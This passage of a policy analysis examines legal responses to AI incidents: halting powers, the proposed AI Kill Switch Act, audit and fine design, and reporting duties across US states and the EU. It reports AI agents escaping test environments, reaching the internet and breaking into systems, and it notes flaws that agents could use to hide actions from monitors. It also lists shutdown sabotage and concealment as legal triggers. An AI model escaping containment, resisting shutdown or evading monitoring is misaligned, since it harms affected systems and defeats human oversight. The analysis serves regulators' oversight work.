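A developer can report an incident on time, warn its competitors and still continue the test that caused it, unless someone has the power to stop the test. CSET (2024) told Congress that "early warning helps little if there can be no response to it". It suggested giving the government authority, perhaps for a limited time, to halt the development or deployment of a dangerous model. A milder suggestion was to let the defenders of critical infrastructure use a model with advanced hacking skills before anyone else.

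### Who can order what

The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe. The last column describes a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Response | European Commission | California, New York and Illinois | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Can demand documents and evaluate the model | Can review the developer's report | Subpoenas and inspections |
| Fix the fault and prove it | Can request a fix and make a company's promises binding | No power to order it | Could order proportionate action, then audit it |
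| Restrict access | Yes | No power to order it | Yes, after an incident |
| Pause training or release | Release in the EU, but no express power over training | No power to order it | Could stop a model from running |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | No power to order it | Yes, after an incident |

The EU's powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a sequence of demands for information, then evaluations, then measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses a request can be fined. If a company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally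 binding and close the matter.

So far the Commission has only asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 29 August. On 6 November, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which took place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and could open investigations next. The formal powers were only three months old in November, and the Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical talks, but a runaway agent could keep operating while those talks took place.

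The Commission also doesn't claim the power to stop a dangerous test before a model escapes. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act doesn't apply during testing, only once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Companies may challenge even that interpretation in court.

In the United States, a state attorney general can ask a judge to restrict a developer's tests. California's attorney general has done this, but he sued four months after the attack. The federal government moved faster against Anthropic in June. The Commerce Department used export controls, which govern who may receive a technology, to restrict access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new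 bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the block as temporary. Export controls can block access to a model, but they are poorly suited to making its developer find and fix a fault.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, but Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

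The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large AI companies keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after a "covered incident", which means that a model:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage
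- hid a capability, intention or action from monitoring
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only one of these requires harm, so the threshold is much lower than California's. But the department must first determine that an incident "has occurred". If a test showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the department could not order anything on that evidence alone. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a wider power than the bill gives, covering systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm. The bill tells the department to consider requiring companies to be able to respond in steps to a "credible risk", for instance by slowing a model down or switching back to an earlier version. But it doesn't expressly let the department order those steps before an incident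 has occurred.

The incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. The department could argue that the exception ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the exercise was still "other structured testing".

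A drafting problem with the revenue test may matter more. The bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If a court applied that test model by model, a model released in July 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025, and the bill could not cover it until 2027. The department would therefore have no power over the newest models. Counting a company's total revenue from AI would solve this.

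Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the whole idea in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubts the government could act fast enough to stop a cyber attack, thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power, and expects companies to treat the legal minimum as all the safety they need. He is probably right about speed. The July attack lasted about three days, and for a week after it ended nobody knew whose agents to shut down. An order could still have prevented a repeat, such as the break-in at OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure six days later.

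### How US bank law forces regulators to act

Officials who have the power to act often delay. In the 1980s, American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many went on losing money, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take set steps when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, so a bank with $100 million in assets and $97 million in debts has capital equal to 3% of its assets.

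The table uses the simplest measure, capital as a share of assets. The law also uses measures that give more weight to risky loans.

| Category | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth and get approval for new branches |
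| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | The regulator must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

A regulator can skip the last step only if it explains in writing why another course would work better, and it must keep reviewing that decision. This makes it much harder to keep a failing bank open just because closing it is unpleasant.

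The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2011 that the system had done little to limit losses after 2007. Every bank that went through the process because its capital had fallen, and then failed, cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, those losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through it. But most regulators told the auditors that the system had benefits, such as more orderly closures.

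But capital falls late in a bank's decline. Borrowers first miss payments, then the bank's earnings drop, and only then do the losses reduce its capital. By that time the bank may be beyond saving. The auditors found that earnings, loan quality and available cash also helped to predict failures, and they recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers. A bank can also collapse faster than any schedule allows. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised in March 2023, when its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and regulators closed it the next.

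### Choosing triggers for AI

For AI, confirmed harm is what capital is for banks: easy to defend in court, but late. The Kill Switch Act's "has occurred" is somewhat earlier, because three of its four incidents need no victim. Test results, escapes and unexplained alerts come earlier still. They also produce more false alarms, so whatever they trigger automatically has to be cheap. A law could set out a schedule like this one:

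| Trigger | Automatic step | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can't explain an alert within a fixed time | Stop that run and preserve its records | Staff find the cause and fix it, or show that the alert was false |
| An agent gets past a safeguard | Stop similar runs and investigate | The repaired safeguard withstands an attack by testers |
| A test of dangerous ability reaches its alert level | Restrict access and have an outsider repeat the test | The repeat test is negative, or new safeguards are ready |
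| The repeat test confirms the result, or an agent enters someone else's system | Pause training and release of that model | An outside body confirms the fix |
| The model has done serious harm and its developer can't contain it | Withdraw it | The authority decides that it is safe to return |

Companies have a reason to stay just below fixed triggers, so Mehta uses these triggers only to supplement his sliding requirements. For surges in capability across the industry, he borrows the idea of "guided discretion" from banking. Officials would have to respond publicly to an index of such surges but could decide what to do. That seems right for pauses across the whole industry, where a mistake is very expensive. Discretion seems less suited to the first two rows of the table, where stopping one run costs little and discretion mostly lets people talk themselves out of acting.

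### When an uncertain warning justifies action

Some warnings won't fit any schedule, so officials also need a way to decide case by case. Suppose a warning has probability p of being true, and would mean a loss of L if it is. A response costs C and averts a share r of the loss. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, while acting costs C plus the loss that remains, p × L × (1 − r). Acting is therefore cheaper when

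p × L × r > C

With a loss of $100 billion, half of it avertable, and a pause that costs $1 billion, the threshold is

p > 1 / (100 × 0.5) = 2%

The next table adds two other responses, with invented costs.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss averted | Worth its cost above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | $1 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| Pause | $1 billion | 50% | 2% |
| Withdraw the model | $20 billion | 80% | 25% |

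Withdrawal is better than doing nothing once p passes 25%, but it is better than a pause only when p is above about 63%. This is because it costs $19 billion more than a pause and averts an extra 30% of the loss, which puts the threshold at 19/30. In the earlier example of 200 assessments, about 15% of first alarms were real, which is enough to justify a pause. Of the alarms that a second test agreed with, about three-quarters were real, which is enough to justify withdrawing the model.

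These conclusions are sensitive to how often dangerous models cause disasters, since a model can be dangerous and never cause one. If only one in ten does, the average loss when a warning is true falls to $10 billion, the threshold for a pause rises to 20%, and a single alarm no longer justifies a pause.

Nobody can estimate p or L well, because there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. The share of the loss averted is nearly as uncertain, since it depends on whether the developer finds the fault during the pause and whether a competitor's model has the same fault. The cost of the pause is the easiest to estimate, because a company knows what idle chips and late sales cost it, though it knows less about what its customers lose. The rule still helps show where people disagree. An official who opposes a $1 billion pause on these figures has to argue that the warning is less than 2% likely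 to be true, or that the loss is smaller or harder to avert than others think.

Aviation shows that even a fairly specific risk estimate can fail to produce a decision. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the flight-control software. The agency told pilots how to handle the fault but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first. The two crashes killed 346 people.

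### What OpenAI's pauses involved

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times between July and September 2026. The details come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and, for September, from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The restart date of the largest run comes from a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*.

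| When | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face attack | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Some restarted fairly soon; many involving the new Astra model were still waiting in mid-August | New controls, checked one workload at a time |
| By mid-August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
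| August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI had planned smaller runs first, to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| September, after an agent reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Agents tried to break out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found |

OpenAI paused only some of its work, and it moved safety research into the new secure environments before other work. A law that allowed only a full stop or none would be a poor fit for this kind of pause. The pauses were also short, which weakens the argument that no company could afford one, although OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays".

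OpenAI's new rule for alerts is the most useful thing for a drafter to copy. If monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, staff let the test continue after an alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models.

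The August improvements did not stop a research model from escaping in September by exploiting a configuration error. OpenAI contained the escape, then had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet. Those flaws were presumably already there when OpenAI resumed training in August.

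No outsider had to approve either restart. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Although the fixes may well work, a company that loses money every day it waits should not be the only judge of whether it is ready.

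### Investigators who cannot punish

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States, and of major accidents in other kinds of transport. It is independent of the agencies that regulate transport. It can demand records and testimony, but it can't fine anyone, take away a licence or order a change. It publishes what happened, states the probable cause and makes recommendations. Plaintiffs may not use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

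The lack of power makes it easier for people to speak openly, and it leaves the Board free to criticise the regulator. If the FAA investigated crashes alone, it would have to report on any mistakes it had made in approving the plane.

GovAI wants independent investigations of AI incidents to be compulsory and to extend to sufficiently serious near misses. It bases its case on the Hugging Face attack, where voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. The EU doesn't require an outside investigation even after a serious incident.

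An AI board would depend on the developer it investigates more than the NTSB depends on manufacturers and airlines. Crash investigators can collect the wreckage themselves, but the evidence from an AI incident is on the developer's servers. The board would need the power to secure logs and a copy of the model on the first day, and to interview the staff who saw the early signs. It would also need the developer's engineers to explain its systems. In NTSB investigations, manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts but may not send lawyers. Such experts could steer the investigation towards a cause that suits their employer, so the board should write the analysis without them.

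Recommendations alone can take decades to work. The NTSB first called for automatic systems to stop trains from colliding after a crash in Connecticut in 1969. Congress required them in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and railways finished installing them in 2020. A law should therefore give the developer and the regulator a deadline, say 90 days, to accept each recommendation or explain publicly why they reject it. The regulator could then use its powers to make the important ones compulsory.

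### Appeals and restarts

Officials can also stop a company without a valid reason. According to Faegre Drinker, a federal court ruled in August that the Defense Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, misread the statute and skipped required procedures. An agency with the power to order a shutdown could make the same mistakes, and the company would lose customers while it waited for a ruling.

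The Kill Switch Act gives a company 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Unless a court intervenes, it must obey in the meantime, which makes sense in an emergency. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that companies facing a restriction or recall in the EU have procedural rights borrowed from product safety law. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, with an exception for urgent cases. The Commission's draft rules for proceedings that can end in a fine also allowed urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

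The bill's biggest omission is that it sets no limit on how long an order lasts and no condition for lifting it. A company that fixed the fault in ten days could stay shut down for months because no official wanted to take responsibility for the restart. An emergency order should expire after perhaps 14 days unless the department renews it with written reasons, and a court should be able to review each renewal quickly.

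The order should also state what the developer must show before it restarts. The FAA did this during its 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX, when it published the software and pilot training changes it proposed to require and took public comments. For an AI model, the developer might have to explain the cause, let outside testers attack the repaired safeguards, and detect escape attempts that the testers had planted without warning. It would then resume with a small run before a large one, as OpenAI planned to do in August. If the developer couldn't find the cause, it could still ask to restart under tighter isolation, but an outside body should decide.

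## Checking compliance and penalising silence

An authority can respond only to the incidents it knows about. If a developer files no reports for a year, it may have had no incidents, or it may have missed some or kept quiet about them. The authority cannot tell which from its files.

The advocacy group ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so California has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi et al. describe the law more generously, saying it empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. ARI seems closer to the truth about incident reports, because although California's attorney general has general powers of investigation, someone first has to suspect that a report is missing.

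### How the 2026 incidents came to light

| Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face noticed an intruder and said so publicly |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI found it while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack |
| False murder tip in Philadelphia | Anthropic found it 72 days later |
| Visa applications | Anthropic told the State Department |
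| Gemini's attacks on three companies | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment |
| Hijacked German website | A Reuters report linked it to OpenAI |

None of these incidents appears to have come to light through a legally required report. Victims were not a reliable source either, since the Australian government missed the breach and the Philadelphia tip went to a spam folder.

The table can't show how many incidents stayed hidden. The best indication is California's allegation that OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of its loss-of-control incidents.

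### Estimating what is missing

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An authority could do the same with incidents. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year, and the authority separately learns of 10 from victims, journalists and employees. If 4 of those 10 are among the 40, the developer seems to report about 40% of its incidents, and the total is about

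40 × 10 / 4 = 100

so roughly 60 are missing. With only ten incidents in the second group, the estimate is very rough, and the true total could be anywhere from about 55 to 330. It is also probably too low. Serious incidents are more likely both to reach the press and to appear in the developer's reports, which makes the developer look more forthcoming than it is.

An inspector who wants to find particular missing reports has to know where to look. Imagine that a developer ran 20,000 agents and failed to report incidents in 10 of the runs. An inspector who reads 300 runs at random, or 1.5% of them, has a chance of only

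1 − 0.985^10 ≈ 14%

of coming across at least one of the ten. But suppose the developer's monitoring raised an alert for each of the ten, and staff closed those alerts along with 490 harmless ones. If the inspector reads 150 of the 500 closed alerts, or 30%, the chance rises to

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

for half the reading. OpenAI's alert of June 2026 would have been among the closed ones. This method finds nothing if the monitoring never raised an alert, so the inspector should also read some runs at random.

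California's Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to read either. The amendments that LawAI published alongside Herbosch's article would let the office compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate specific questions, and examine the developer's systems with outside experts.

### Executives, employees and outsiders

A law can also make executives vouch for their company's reports. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. An executive can still plead ignorance. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the Act, blamed his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

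OpenAI's leaders could probably have signed such a certificate in good faith in June 2026, because they had not learned that the agents' messages were significant. A certificate would be more useful if it stated what the executive had done to find out, such as getting written confirmation from every team running agents that it had passed on its unexplained alerts.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which put the RAISE Act into its final form, contains a weaker version of this duty. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would risk a penalty under this rule for falsely claiming to have had no dangerous incidents, but not for saying nothing.

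Employees often know about an incident long before an inspector could. National Law Review notes that SB 53 lets safety staff sue over retaliation and ask a court for an early injunction, but offers them no reward. Under American car safety law, whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of the money the government collects in large cases. In 2021 NHTSA, the car safety regulator, paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had reported that Hyundai was too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. At the same rates, a $1 million fine would bring a whistleblower at most $300,000, which may not persuade an engineer whose shares are worth millions to come forward.

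Outside researchers could use honeypots to look for escaped agents. Honeypots are computers set up to look like easy targets and record whoever attacks them. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov logged more than eight million attack attempts in about three months and identified eight that might have come from AI agents. An authority with its own honeypots could ask developers whether a suspected agent was theirs, then check whether they had reported the escape. It would catch few escapes, because most agents would never come across a honeypot.

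Comparing one company's filings in different places costs much less. According to Herbosch, Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets European regulators share information with their American counterparts. If a company reported an incident to the EU but not to New York, New York's office would have a reason to ask why. The gap would not prove a violation, because the two laws define incidents differently. Investor prospectuses and cyber insurance claims would be worth comparing too, since companies have their own reasons to mention incidents in them.

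### Who audits the developers

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, but the developer can require the auditor to work on the premises and take no copies. The auditor must describe any material deviations from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

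The audit might not cover incident reports, however. The law calls for an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which deals mainly with safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15. Latham & Watkins read the audit as covering the whole Act, and another part of the Act gives that reading some support, because it treats a federal law as equivalent only if that law requires audits of incident reporting. An auditor would also check some incident handling under Section 10 alone, because a developer's framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Still, a developer's lawyers could cite the word "Section" to refuse to hand over incident files, and legislators could prevent that by changing it to "Act".

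Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

California has started with the auditors instead. Mondaq's review of the state's 2026 legislation describes two new laws:

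- AB 1405 sets up a public register and bars anyone who isn't on it from carrying out the AI audits it covers. From 2029 auditors must meet rules on independence and transparency, and keep their records for at least ten years.
- SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September, tells a state agency to set qualifications for "independent verification organizations", which would check AI systems against laws and standards.

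But SB 53 still does not require an audit. An earlier draft would have required one from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Frontier developers will therefore have no duty to use California's register of auditors. Illinois will require audits but will not have a register.

### When the audited company pays

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law prohibits payments that depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year if the report is harsh.

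An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' reports depend heavily on how the auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors found only 7% of plants over the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. The researchers changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

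Judging whether a developer followed its safety framework is harder than measuring smoke, and repeating an AI audit would cost far more than repeating a smoke measurement. But assigning auditors and pooling fees would not be difficult. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its law, and it could collect audit fees the same way. There are few qualified auditors, so random assignment might not have many to draw from, but the state could at least stop developers from dismissing an auditor without its consent.

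### Fines and the incentive to hide

The table follows Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* for California, the New York State Senate's text, National Law Review's summary of the Illinois law, and the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | The attorney general, in court |
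| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The attorney general, in court |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The attorney general, in court |
| AI Act (EU) | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it |

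Suppose a company with a turnover of $20 billion hides an incident, and there is a 30% chance that the authorities find out. The expected fine in California is at most

$1 million × 0.3 = $0.3 million

and in the EU it is at most

3% × $20 billion × 0.3 = $180 million

or 600 times as much. If reporting the incident would cost the company $5 million in lawsuits and lost business, California's fine would not make reporting worthwhile even if discovery were certain. The EU's maximum would be enough with a chance of discovery below 1%.

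These are maximum figures, and the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The state fines can add up for a company that hides many incidents. If a court counted 80 unreported incidents as separate violations, the maximum would be $80 million in California and $238 million in New York ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other 79). Concealing a single incident, which could be the important one, would still cost very little, at most $1 million in either state.

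Legislators considered much larger fines. New York cut its maximum from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a training run that cost $140 million, the maximum fines would have been $14 million and $42 million. A fine based on computing cost would also have applied to a laboratory with rich investors but no revenue.

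### Honda's missing claims

Honda's case shows that a large company can fail to report most of the claims it is required to for more than a decade. Between 2003 and 2014 it told NHTSA about 1,144 claims of death or injury and omitted 1,729, so the regulator saw about 40% of the total. Honda blamed mistakes in entering and coding data, and an overly narrow view of what counted as a written claim. An employee noticed a problem in 2011 and NHTSA raised a discrepancy the next year, but Honda did not follow up properly until 2014.

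In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $35 million for leaving death and injury claims out of its early warning reports, and another $35 million for leaving out warranty and similar claims. Each fine was the legal maximum at the time. The first came to about $20,000 per missing claim, and the total was less than 0.1% of Honda's yearly sales. That December, Fiat Chrysler also agreed to pay $70 million for gaps in its early warning reports.

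If Honda's explanation is right, it failed to report incidents without anyone deciding to hide them, because staff applied a narrow definition and used a faulty database, and managers did not check. An AI developer could fail to report incidents in the same way if its monitoring and legal teams used different categories. An honest mistake of this kind would not be a complete defence, because the EU can fine a company for negligence as well as intent, and the state laws penalise a failure to report without mentioning motive.

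### When fines produce too many reports

Large fines can make companies report far too much. Say that staff think an event has probability q of being reportable, the report would cost c, and there is a chance d that the authority would discover an omission and impose a fine F. Reporting is then cheaper than silence when

q × d × F > c

If reporting an event costs a company $50,000 and an unreported event has a 30% chance of being discovered, a $1 million fine makes it worthwhile to report any event that is at least 17% likely to count as reportable. A $600 million fine lowers that threshold to about 0.03%, so the company would report almost anything.

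The economist Előd Takáts analysed this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) for banks that must report suspicious transactions. In his model, a bank can see how suspicious each transaction is, but the government can't, and it has limited time to investigate. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering. As the fine rises, the bank starts reporting transactions it finds less suspicious. Eventually it reports everything, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing, because they can't tell which transactions to investigate first.

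American banks filed about 163,000 reports in 2000 and 567,000 in 2006, as the government imposed larger fines. Takáts notes that prosecutions for money laundering fell as reports rose, as his model predicts. That evidence is suggestive at best, because the FBI also moved many agents to counter-terrorism after September 2001. The total has since grown to about 4.7 million in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 19,000 every working day, partly because more kinds of firms now have to report.

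Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee would be a mistake for AI, because companies already have too little reason to report near misses. His explanation that over-reporting comes from doubt is more useful. A bank can rarely be sure that a customer is a criminal, but a developer can usually establish whether its agent used an account outside its task. If the law lists observable events like that, q is close to 0 or 1 and a high fine produces few pointless reports. The largest fines should therefore apply to companies that knowingly conceal such an event, and much smaller ones to companies that misjudge a doubtful case.

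### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have fined an AI developer for failing to report an incident. The laws in New York and Illinois are not yet in force, and California considers the best-known incident to have fallen below its threshold. Authorities have used other laws instead.

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency is seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and reportedly plans to question the companies' top executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The suits against OpenAI by California and eight other states also rely at least partly on the company's safety claims. Such cases are easier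 to bring against a company that made reassuring claims than against one that stayed silent.

The European Commission has directly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had. Under Article 101, a company that ignores a formal request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the reporting duty. The Commission would also only have to prove that the company left an incident out of its answer, not that the incident met the Act's disputed definition of "serious".

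The states could copy this without waiting for an incident by requiring every large developer to answer a short list of factual questions each quarter, such as how many times an agent reached the internet without permission. A developer would have to write "zero" if it had nothing to report, and could be fined if that answer was false.

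## Aligning duties across states and countries

When one AI incident affects several places, the developer has to report it separately to each government that requires a report. None of the four main laws accepts a report filed under another.

### One incident, four reports

Suppose a released frontier model escapes its developer's control and shuts down hospital computers in Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and Paris, and a patient dies in each city. The developer's location hardly affects whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois apply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that a developer is covered if it has users in one of the three states, which includes effectively every major frontier developer in the world. Gluck (2026), in *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, notes that New York's law expressly covers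 only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, but a model running in a Manhattan hospital presumably qualifies.

| Law | Who receives the report | Can a report under a federal rule replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, once the office approves the federal rule |
| RAISE Act | New York's DIGIT office | Yes, on the same condition, but the office must get a copy |
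| SB 315 | Illinois' emergency management agency and its attorney general | Yes, if the federal rule also requires outside audits |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

The developer owes four reports to five offices, with deadlines between 72 hours and 15 days. It may also have to send a copy to a French authority. In urgent cases, the three state laws require notice within 24 hours to any appropriate authority. They use the same wording for this duty, so one call to the FBI could arguably satisfy all three. Other laws may require further reports. If patients' records leaked, for example, EU data protection law would normally require notice to a privacy regulator within 72 hours.

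The extra paperwork within the United States is modest. The three states ask for almost the same information, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois' definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. Suppose a developer files 80 reports a year and each extra copy takes a lawyer two hours. Three extra copies of each report take

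80 × 3 × 2 = 480 hours

or about a quarter of one employee's year. If all fifty states had such a law with one office each, the 49 extra copies would take 7,840 hours, the work of about four employees. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford that.

Different definitions of a reportable event create more work than sending extra copies of a report, because lawyers have to decide separately under each law whether an event counts. The EU's definition already differs from the states', and the states' definitions could diverge as legislators amend them.

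### When a federal report can count

The equivalence clause in SB 53 is meant to prevent duplicate reports to California and the federal government. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to deal with catastrophic risk and has incident reporting requirements substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. Once a developer declares to the office that it will comply by following the approved federal rule, following that rule satisfies California's reporting duty, and breaking it violates California law. The office must withdraw its approval if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions for approval.

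Because the clause includes guidance documents, California could make voluntary federal advice enforceable against companies that choose this route. The federal guidance of October 2026 could qualify, but the office would first have to find that the guidance's reporting standards are at least as strict as California's.

The federal rule does not have to require a report to California, so the state might not learn of incidents. New York's version of the clause closes this gap. A developer that uses it must send the state a copy of each federal report when it sends the original, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

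Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits, but a developer that follows such a rule satisfies the whole Illinois act, not just the reporting duty.

No federal reporting law exists yet for the states to approve, but the bills in Congress show how the states' equivalence clauses might work. Under Moran's bill, New York would have to decide whether a one-week deadline for reporting is "substantially equivalent" to its own three days. The FRONTIER Act matches New York's deadline and requires outside review, so it has a better chance of being approved in all three states.

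The clauses don't cover reports to other states. A New York report already contains everything on California's form and is due sooner, so California could accept a copy without losing any information or time. Allowing this would add only a few words to the statute.

The states could also pass reports to one another. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which could include California or the EU. The laws in California and Illinois mention only the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, so officials there may doubt that they can send reports to New York in return.

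In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU cybersecurity and data protection laws, so that a company could file one report that would reach every authority concerned. The three states could build a similar portal without changing any of their definitions.

### The dispute over pre-emption

Congress could end the duplication by passing a federal law that overrides (pre-empts) the state laws, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

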